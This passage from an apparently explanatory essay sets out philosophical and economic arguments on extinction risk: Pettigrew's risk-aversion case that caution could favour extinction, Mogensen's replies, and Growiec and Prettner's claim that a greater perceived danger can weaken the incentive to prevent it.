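Rejecting transitivity isn't an easy solution either, since it can produce the kind of choice cycle that arises when people ignore small differences in extinction risk. A bound seems easiest to accept for wealth and hardest to accept for the number of people who suffer or die, which is mostly what matters in the case of extinction.

### When caution favors extinction

People can be cautious about survival as well as extinction, because a long future might be terrible. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) argues that even moderate risk aversion could lead people to prefer extinction.

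He considers four futures and measures their value in years of extremely happy life:

| Future | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 1 in 100,000 | 10^19 |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | About 99% | 10^11 |
| Extinction within a century | 1% | 10^4 |
| Long and miserable | 1 in 10 million | −10^19 |

The long happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, so the expected value of the future is strongly positive. Pettigrew calculates that a donation that lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 would add about a billion years of extremely happy life on average.

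He then replaces expected value with the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, which allows people to give extra weight to worse outcomes. In his main example, the weight of the best outcome is its probability raised to the power of 1.5. Someone with this cautious but hardly extreme attitude would rather see 35 new species of bird for certain than have an even chance of seeing 100 or none.

In the table, the weight of the long happy future falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, while the weight of the long miserable future rises from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 6.7 million. The miserable future now has almost five times the weight of the happy one, and the mediocre future is worth too little to make up the difference. The cautious person should therefore donate to an organization that works for a peaceful end to humanity. If extinction is a gain overall, the break-even formula no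 longer limits the risk people should take.

Pettigrew extends the conclusion to people who aren't cautious. He imagines eight climbers roped together below a dangerous stretch. They agree on how good reaching the summit would be and how bad an injury would be, but three would turn back and five would go on. He thinks the leader should turn back, because a choice that might seriously harm others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people are averse to risk, and future people will probably be too, so perhaps everyone should choose on their behalf as a cautious person would. He does not recommend acting on this. He says many will take it as a reason to reject the assumptions about value that lead to it, and that he doesn't know what conclusion to draw.

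The result depends heavily on the invented probabilities. If the long miserable future had a chance of 1 in 100 million instead of 1 in 10 million, the happy future would get about twice as much weight as the miserable one, and the same cautious person would prefer survival. Nobody knows the probability of either future to within a factor of ten. Pettigrew shows that his result holds for many different chances of extinction, but the difference here comes from the chance of the miserable future.

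The result also depends on what makes a future valuable. If art, science and other achievements made the long happy future more than about 2.5 times as good, without making the miserable one any worse, the person in Pettigrew's example would prefer survival. A slightly more cautious person would still prefer extinction even if these achievements made the happy future eight times as good. Someone who thinks humanity is valuable for its own sake might say that the miserable future has this value too. Pettigrew replies that people value humanity for what it might do, which it never does in the miserable future.

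Mogensen objects that the argument treats extinction as a safe option. After human extinction, other animals might suffer or flourish, and another technological power might emerge, perhaps the AI that destroyed humanity. Human values are at least easier to predict than those of such a power.

He also shows that uncertainty about the rest of the universe can change what a cautious person should prefer. Suppose she can add 2 units of welfare to the world for certain, or take an even chance of adding 1 or 4. If she squares probabilities instead of raising them to the power of 1.5, as in the earlier example, the gamble is worth 1 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.75, so she should take the certain 2. But suppose the world already contains 0, 5 or 10 units, with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%, so that neither option gives a certain total. The world's weighted value is then 5.4 with the safe option and 5.57 with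 the gamble, so she should gamble.

Mogensen adds to Pettigrew's example a 20% chance that the rest of the universe contains 10^25 units of happiness and a 20% chance that it contains as much suffering. Even people far more cautious than the one Pettigrew describes should then prefer survival. This is a strong reply to the calculation, but it would be strange to take comfort in it, since someone who became certain that the rest of the universe was empty would have to prefer extinction again.

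The argument from the climbers has a different weakness. Mogensen points out that respecting other people's attitudes to risk means asking how good each option is for each of them. The leader can do this for her fellow climbers, who exist whatever she decides. It doesn't work for future people who will exist only if humanity survives, because an option in which they never exist has no value for them, good or bad.

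### Why a greater danger can weaken the incentive

The break-even formula assumes that people give future losses their full weight. Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that acknowledging the risk of extinction gives people a reason to discount the future. If humanity may not exist in fifty years, a benefit that would arrive then is worth less today.

They distinguish this risk from the ordinary risk of death. To a purely selfish person, both risks matter for the same reason, since either could prevent her from enjoying what she saves. But parents who care about their children can still value a future they won't live to see. In a stable population, births replace deaths, so a family that cares equally about all its generations doesn't need to discount the future because individuals die. No number of children protects the family against everyone dying at once. If the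 yearly risk of extinction is M, it should multiply the value of a benefit t years away by

(1 − M)^t

A benefit fifty years away keeps 95% of its value if the yearly risk of extinction is 0.1%, but only 36% if the risk is 2%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to believe in a greater danger will become more impatient and less willing to invest in preventing it, which could make extinction more likely still. They make an exception for measures that people believe will work, since people can approve such a measure and lower their estimate of the danger at the same time.

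That exception covers much of what prevention is supposed to do. Halving a constant yearly risk of 0.1% for good raises humanity's expected future from 1,000 years to 2,000, while halving a risk of 2% raises it from 50 to 100. Halving the higher risk adds fewer years, as in Thorstad's model, but fifty more years for everyone would still be worth a great deal. High risk most reduces the value of slow measures, such as research that will take decades to make humanity safer, because humanity may not survive long enough to benefit.

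Growiec and Prettner also observe that governments now mostly behave as if the risk were close to zero. People who think there is no risk have no reason to spend anything on reducing it. Acknowledging the risk can only strengthen their incentive to spend, even if believing in an even greater risk would later weaken that incentive.
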